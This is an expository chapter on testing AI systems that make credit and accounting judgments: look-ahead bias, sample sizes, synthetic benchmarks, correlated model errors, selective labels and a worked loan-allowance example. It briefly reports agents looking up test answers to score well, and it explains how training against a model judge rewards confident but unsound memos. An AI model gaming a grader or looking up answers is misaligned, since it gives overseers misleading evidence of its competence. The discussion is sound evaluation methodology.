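Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work reliably. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) recommended training models only on text written before the period under study. This prevents the problem if the text is dated correctly, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) offers a standard test for such models. But models trained this way are expensive to build and usually small. One that Gao and colleagues describe has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 70 billion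 for the Llama model they tested. A bank deciding whether to trust a leading commercial model therefore learns little from the score of a much smaller one.

Testing the commercial model on events after its training cutoff avoids this problem, but only if the cutoff date is correct. During Kim and colleagues' study, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo with training data up to December 2023 instead of April. To be safe, the researchers repeated their test on the older version.

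Training data can also contain hints of an outcome that comes after the model's cutoff. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used only papers that journals accepted or rejected after the cutoff, but an author's website might already have listed a paper as under revision at a particular journal. When the researchers asked the model directly, it named the right journal for one paper whose review had begun before the cutoff, and they excluded that paper. Similarly, training data may include a rating agency's warning about a company, published months before the downgrade. Using the warning is fair in a forecast, but it makes the model look better at analysing accounts than it is.

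The cleanest test is to record the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The grader then doesn't have to trust the vendor's training cutoff date or worry that a search engine might have revealed the outcome to the model, but has to wait for the outcome before scoring the forecast.

### A thousand loans to check one percentage point

Suppose a model gives every loan in a group a 1% chance of default within a year, and the true chance is 2%. The lender would set aside half of what it needs. The number of independent loans a grader needs to detect the error is

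*n* = [(1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*)))/(*q* − *p*)]²

where *p* is the stated probability and *q* the true one. The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a correct forecast to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a wrong one. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.02, *n* is about 980.

With 1,000 loans, the model's 1% default rate implies 10 defaults. If that rate is right, the chance of 17 or more defaults is under 3%, so a grader could reasonably reject the model's figure if 17 occur. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of reaching 17 is about 78%, so the grader would still miss a twofold error more than one time in five. For very safe borrowers, distinguishing a 0.2% default rate from 0.1% requires nearly 10,000 loans.

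These numbers are for independent defaults, and correlated loans provide less information, as in the recession example. With a correlation of 0.0005, the grader needs about 2,000 loans instead of 1,000. If the correlation is 0.01, no portfolio provides more information in one year than 100 independent loans, so the grader would need at least ten independent years of data.

A lender that makes 100 one-year loans a month needs ten months to make 1,000 and another year to see the last of them mature. A commercial model is unlikely to stay available that long, so the lender may end up with test results for a model it can no longer buy. Gao and colleagues used a model that anyone can download and keep, partly because companies may update or retire the models they sell access to, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT 3.5.

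### Scoring loans before their outcomes are known

A grader can test a model on old loans without waiting for outcomes, but only if the test withholds each outcome from the model until it would have been known. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public datasets with 1.24 million loans, companies and card accounts. Their main test presents applications one at a time, and the model must score each one on arrival, having learned only from loans whose outcomes would have been known by then. If each outcome becomes known 1,000 applications later, the model scores application 5,000 using at most the first 4,000 outcomes.

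Splitting the data by issue date doesn't keep later outcomes out of the training data. Liashkov and colleagues cite a test that trains models on LendingClub loans issued before 2016 and scores them on loans issued in 2016. A loan issued in December 2015 could not have been repaid or defaulted by January 2016, yet its outcome is in the training data. The insurance study had the same fault. Keeping only finished loans adds another distortion, because the newest loans left in the training data are those that defaulted or were repaid unusually early.

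Liashkov and colleagues also removed columns that lenders filled in after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a defaulter. They report how the AUC changes with the number of outcomes the model is given. This helps a new lender, which starts with no outcomes and needs to know how soon a model can rank its applicants.

*PaMIR* doesn't test whether a model is right to put a default risk at 1% rather than 2%, because it scores only how the model ranks risks and accepts only datasets with a default rate of at least 3% (the overall rate is 23%). The datasets have no common calendar, so the test also can't show how a model performs when a recession begins between the loan and its outcome.

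The delay also does not protect against what a language model learned before the test. *PaMIR* controls which outcomes a model learns from during the test, but the tables are public and may have been in a language model's training data. The delay protects much better when the test uses an ordinary statistical model, which starts untrained.

### Invented companies with known probabilities

A grader who invents the borrowers can know each one's true probability of default. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with short credit memos. It defines a set of factors for an imaginary company, the probability of every combination of factors, and a fixed rule for which combinations lead to default. The memo reveals only some of the factors. The true probability of default is the probability-weighted share of combinations matching the memo that lead to default. For example,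 if default requires two independent hidden problems with chances of 30% and 40%, the true probability is 12%.

One memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy. The company has strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and three customers provide 80.7% of its revenue. The true probability of default within a year is 12.3%. The model can't deduce that probability from the memo alone, so it also gets example memos with their outcomes (25 in the main comparison).

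Dai and colleagues score the answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *q*, this is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The score is zero when *q* = *p* and grows as they move apart. For the healthcare company, an answer of 10% scores 0.003 and an answer of 25% scores 0.050. Neither score depends on luck, because the grader never has to wait to see whether the company defaults.

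The same formula shows why it takes many real loans to detect an error that one invented case reveals at once. If the true probability is 2% and the stated one is 1%, the divergence is 0.0039, which is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that each loan provides in favour of the right figure. After 1,000 independent loans the expected total is 3.9, or odds of about 50 to 1.

Scoring forecasts against known probabilities also removes the advantage of knowing the outcome. If the healthcare company defaulted and a model with access to the answers reported 99%, it would do well in an ordinary backtest. Scored against the true probability, it would get 3.7, far worse than an honest forecast of 25% would. Dai and colleagues found that agents could get every outcome right by looking up the test answers, but their average accuracy against the true probabilities was below the best that the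 memos allowed.

Of the 16 models in the main comparison, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities in the credit cases. This shows that it was good at learning an unfamiliar pattern from a few examples, which is part of a credit analyst's work. But Dai and colleagues chose the factors, their probabilities and the rule, and real companies may not fail in the same way. The memos also state each fact plainly, while a real borrower may hide its problems. A model that knows a lot about real healthcare companies could do worse than one that knows nothing about them but learns the invented rule.

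## Which grading methods carry over to AI recommendations

An AI system can produce any of the judgments described in the earlier chapters, and a grader has much the same evidence about its work as about a person's. How useful that evidence is depends on the kind of judgment.

| Judgment | When an outcome arrives | Who corrects errors | How far experts differ | What distorts the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
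| Insurance reserve | As claims settle, over a year to ten years or more | The insurer, every year | Rarely measured; premiums for one risk had a median gap of 55% | Deliberate caution, delayed payments |
| Loan-loss allowance | Over the life of the loans | The bank, as forecasts change | Banks rank borrowers alike but disagree on the level of risk | One economy drives all the loans |
| Published accounts | Never; at most a correction | The company, its auditor or the SEC | Rarely measured | Perhaps two-thirds of misstatements stay hidden |
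| Goodwill | Never | The company, by a write-down | Discount rates 1.5 points apart are common | Hindsight, persuasive memos |
| Credit rating | On default, which is rare for safe borrowers | The agency, by a downgrade | Agencies split most often on banks and insurers | The mix of borrowers, issuers who choose their rater |
| Property valuation | On sale, if the owner sells | Courts, for errors beyond about 10–15% | Opposing experts average 22% apart | Valuers who know the agreed price |
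| Company valuation | Yearly for the forecasts, never for the discount rate | Courts, in a few disputes | Median gap of 25% in value per share | One analyst's answer used as the key |

Comparison with experts is possible in every row. It requires several experts to judge the same file without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. They also have to work without AI help, because five analysts who consult the same model may not give five independent opinions. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the AI's answer is defensible.

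A grader can score an AI system against outcomes if someone recorded its forecasts before the outcomes were known and there are enough cases that don't all depend on the same shock. The grader also needs outcomes for every case, or a way to allow for the missing ones.

Official corrections can show that a system overlooks known errors, but not that it raises false alarms, because accounts that nobody corrected may still be wrong.

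Inspecting the reasoning works if the inspector can change the file and run the system again. The written explanation alone is weak evidence. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), model judges that checked whether instructions had been followed gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time when rerun, but their stated reasons varied from run to run.

### Many runs, few opinions

Unlike a person, an AI system that keeps no memory of earlier runs can't recognise a case it has already seen. A grader can therefore give it the same file a hundred times and measure directly how much its recommendations vary.

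The scatter is only part of the error. Suppose a bank will lose 10 million on a group of loans, and an AI system's estimates average 13 million with a standard deviation of 2 million. The mean squared error of a single run is 3² + 2² = 13. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to 3² + 0.2² = 9.04, and more runs can't reduce it below 9. The typical error falls only from 3.6 million to 3.0 million.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both the spread and the shared error in 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. Averaging 30 runs of a model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the runs had scattered around the right answer, but the runs, though independent, scattered around the same wrong value. After debate between runs, the spread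 fell by 93% and the shared error stayed the same, so a grader would have been wrong to treat the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Averaging also helps more when a system's runs differ more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of ten forecasts was clearly better than a single forecast across 1,610 questions. But in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made a financial forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses. Averaging the three runs could remove only about two-thirds of the other 4%, which was variance between runs for the same response.

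Using different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. By the formula used earlier for correlated loans, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, much less than expected from nine independent judges who were each right about two-thirds of the time.

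Choosing a second model from another family lowers the correlation between errors but may barely reduce the mistakes that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

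If two judges each accept 15% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 2.3% of them. That share rises to 6.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, and to 5.6% at their cross-family average of 0.26. A second judge that makes fewer errors can therefore be more useful than one from a different company. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them, but by another method the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

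Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model on a panel gets the same problem wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about eight such problems. Chen compares this to the models that analysts used for CDOs. But mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and with only 17 such problems, a few would matter.

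Forecasts need a more careful measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions, and contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of the 0.77 comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 10 points for events that happen half the time, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because both are measured against the same outcomes. The figure for people also comes from a different study, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

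Ross, So and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from finance in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven models to trade in 64 invented market situations and found that more capable models behaved more alike. After removing each model's response to mispricing, they calculated that averaging any number of such models would eliminate only about half of the remaining variance.

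A grader could also ask one model for several estimates in a single answer. Making more than one estimate sometimes helps people, because a second guess can correct part of the error in the first. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested the method on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no consistent benefit. In one experiment, asking a model to attach a weight to each estimate increased its average error on probability calculations by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for estimates without weights. Asking for the arithmetic in short steps worked much better.

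### From an estimate to a recommendation

An accurate estimate can lead to bad advice. Suppose an AI system correctly puts an applicant's chance of default at 5%. A lender that earns 600 if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if they default can expect to make 0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 6,000 = 270, so it should lend. A lender that earns only 300 can expect to lose 15, so it should refuse. The general rule is to lend if the chance of default is below

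gain if repaid / (gain if repaid + loss on default)

which is 9.1% for one lender and 4.8% for the other. A broker who earns a commission on each loan and bears none of the losses would gain from recommending both.

Good advice can also rest on a poor estimate. The lender with the 9.1% threshold would approve the loan whether the system estimated a 2% or an 8% chance of default, so a record of good approvals is weak evidence that the system's probabilities are good enough to set an allowance.

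Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, have a tool that keeps the two steps apart. It scores the risk that someone under arrest will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A separate formula combines the scores with the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and recommends either release or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a trial of 1,891 cases that randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Whether the judge did better than the tool alone depended on how bad each kind of mistake was considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail order was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

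Someone has to specify the purpose and the costs before a grader can score a recommendation. Experts who fill in those details themselves will disagree even if they accept the same estimate.

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on and graded six models' recommendations without knowing which model had written each one. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting the experts' standard on 56.9% of the questions. Experts also answered 33 of the questions themselves, and their answers met the standard 92.4% of the time. But the gap between experts and models is wider because the experts who wrote those answers had also written the grading checklists, and because they had rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model failed to satisfy the checklist. The graders agreed only moderately. Two of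 them would rank a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Defaults on loans nobody made

A bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it lends to them. This is the selective-labels problem, and following an AI system's advice can make it worse. If the bank refuses reliable applicants on the system's advice, it never learns that they would have repaid.

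*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on the size of the problem. The online lender Monedo approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally have refused. Among the randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, which implies that 73–84% of those it refused would have fallen behind.

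A lender can deal with the missing outcomes in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption:

| Remedy | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Lend to a random sample of applicants | Future applicants will resemble the sample |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones | Loan officers saw nothing relevant that the data omit |
| Estimate the missing outcomes with an existing scorecard | The scorecard is roughly right about refused applicants |
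| Compare lenient and strict loan officers | Applicants reach each officer more or less at random |
| Calculate a range of possible results | Refused applicants are worse than approved ones by no more than a stated amount |
| Show the AI's advice for a random half of applications | The advice affects repayment only through the decision |

Random lending gives the clearest answer, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that it is very costly because the lender has to accept high-risk applicants. Estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants is cheaper and worked well at Monedo. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a scoring model only on approved applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. Including refused applicants, with a scorecard's estimate of how likely each was to default, reduced the error to 0.01. Most ways of using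 refused applicants in training improved the model little, and assuming they would all have defaulted made it much worse.

When little is known about the refused applicants, it is more honest to report a range than a single default rate. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 18 of them default. If the bank makes no assumptions about the other 400, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.8% to 41.8%. If it assumes that refused applicants would default between one and four times as often as approved ones, the range narrows to 3.0–6.6%. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this kind of method to data from a large Australian bank and found that the predicted risks varied meaningfully with the assumption. *Hidden Tails* (2026) adds a way to choose which missing outcomes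 to pay for, ranking them by how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the last remedy in the table for their bail trial. It can compare decisions with and without AI advice even though many outcomes stay hidden. Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without the AI's advice | 600 | 540 | 60 |
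| Officers with the AI's advice | 620 | 565 | 55 |

Nobody knows how many reliable applicants the officers refused. But random assignment made the number of reliable applicants about the same in each group, so officers with the advice must have wrongly refused about 25 fewer. They also approved five fewer borrowers who defaulted, for a total of about 30 fewer mistakes. Some of that difference could be luck because the groups were small. The comparison is also unreliable if the advice changes the interest rate, because a higher rate can itself cause a default.

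When outcomes stay hidden for ethical reasons, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients and keeps them separate from observed recoveries. A bank could do the same for refused applicants, as long as it doesn't count an expert's estimate as an observed repayment.

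### Training a model to pass

A test becomes less informative once a developer trains a model to do well on it. Suppose 20% of a model's memos on loan losses are sound. A model judge accepts 90% of the sound memos and 40% of the unsound ones, because some unsound memos have a confident style that it always accepts. Half of all the memos pass, and 36% of those are sound. If the developer then trains the model to write only the kinds of memo that passed, in the same proportions, the pass rate doubles to 100%, but the share of sound memos rises only from 20% to 36%. More training with the same judge can't fix the remaining unsound memos, because the judge already accepts all of them.

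The GAUGE fine-tuning experiment is modest evidence that AI models learn what will be accepted in valuation, because the trained model gained mostly on items with numerical rules and did worse on assumptions. People also learn what will be accepted, as home appraisers seem to do when they know the agreed price.

Shared errors make model judges riskier to use for training than for grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself. Gorbett and colleagues note that developers already use model judges to provide rewards in training. Such a judge would reward a model for the mistakes the two share, though neither study trained a model to measure this effect.

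A bank that buys an AI system can protect itself by keeping some files and expert answers hidden from the vendor. It should also use a different judge from the one the vendor trained against, and have people check a sample of that judge's marks.

### Grading one recommendation on a loan-loss allowance

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to small businesses in 10,000 equal loans, and an AI system recommends raising the loss allowance from $14 million to $20 million. The grader first writes down what the allowance is for. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (2026) explains that under international rules, the allowance is a probability-weighted sum of the cash the bank expects to lose. Any extra cushion belongs in the bank's capital, as with insurance reserves.

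The grader then checks the calculation. The system's memo gives a mild scenario a 70% chance, with 3% of loans defaulting, and a recession a 30% chance, with 8% defaulting. The bank loses 40% of a defaulted loan in both. On $1 billion of loans, the losses would be $12 million (3% × 40% × $1 billion) and $32 million, so the allowance should be 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 32 = $18 million. The system's spreadsheet used a 40% chance of recession, which gives $20 million, so the grader records a $2 million error and corrects it. The allowance also depends on the period it covers. *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026) notes that international rules, unlike the American ones, count only the next 12 months unless credit risk has risen significantly. Credit risk has risen significantly in this case, so the 12-month limit does not apply.

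Next, the grader runs the system 100 times on the unchanged file, with the spreadsheet error corrected each time. The estimates average $18 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. The grader then changes last year's allowance in the file from $14 million to $10 million, which should make no difference because the calculation doesn't use it. Over another 100 runs, the average falls to $16.5 million. The standard error of this $1.5 million drop is only $0.14 million, so the system is clearly anchoring on last year's figure. With one run of each version, the standard error would have been $1.4 million, and the grader could not have distinguished the drop from random variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) likewise compares the effect of changing a patient's identity with how much the answers vary when nothing changes.

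Inputs that should affect the estimate need testing as well. If the share lost after default rises from 40% to 50%, the allowance should rise by a quarter. The grader can also ask, in separate runs, for the probability that more than 3% of loans will default and the probability that 3% or fewer will. The two should add up to 100%, so if the answers average 60% and 55%, the grader knows at least one is wrong without waiting to see how many loans default. This is a variant of a check that Gorbett and colleagues use. It misses wrong answers that add up to 100%, such as 60% and 40% when the true figures are 20% and 80%.

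Five credit specialists from different banks now work from the original file, without using AI or seeing the system's answer. Each gives the probability of a recession, the default rates and the share lost, and then says separately how much the bank should set aside and why. Their estimates are $13, $15, $17, $19 and $26 million. The system's $18 million equals their average, so it is defensible. Its answers vary much less from run to run than the specialists' estimates differ from each other, but that shows only that it is consistent. Other specialists then grade all six memos without knowing who wrote them.

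Before any results arrive, the grader records the system's forecasts for the coming year, along with the date, the exact instructions and the model version. The system forecasts that 1% of loans will default in the first year in the mild scenario and 3% in a recession. Comparing these forecasts with actual defaults gives early evidence, but that evidence can mislead, as the first revision of National Lloyds' insurance claims did. The grader should therefore check how well first-year defaults predicted final losses on older loans.

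The grader follows every loan to the end, including any that the bank sells or refinances. A loan counts as no loss if the borrower catches up in full, and money recovered after a default reduces the loss. Refused applicants do not complicate the grading because the allowance covers only loans the bank has made. But the bank may have caused some of the defaults if it reacted to the higher allowance by cutting off credit.

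Suppose the recession never comes, 3.4% of the loans default and the bank loses 38% of each, or $12.9 million in total. The fair comparison is with the system's $12 million forecast for the mild scenario. If defaults within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.005, the default rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so a rate of 3.4% could easily occur by chance even if the 3% forecast was sound. This outcome is almost no test of the 30% chance of a recession.

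The grader should report each result separately. A single score could be high because the estimate is defensible and the forecast is close, and so hide the influence of last year's allowance on the system's answer. That fault matters most when the economy changes quickly, because the system would then be slow to raise the allowance. With separate results, the bank can see that it should remove last year's figure from the file and repeat the test before relying on the system again.
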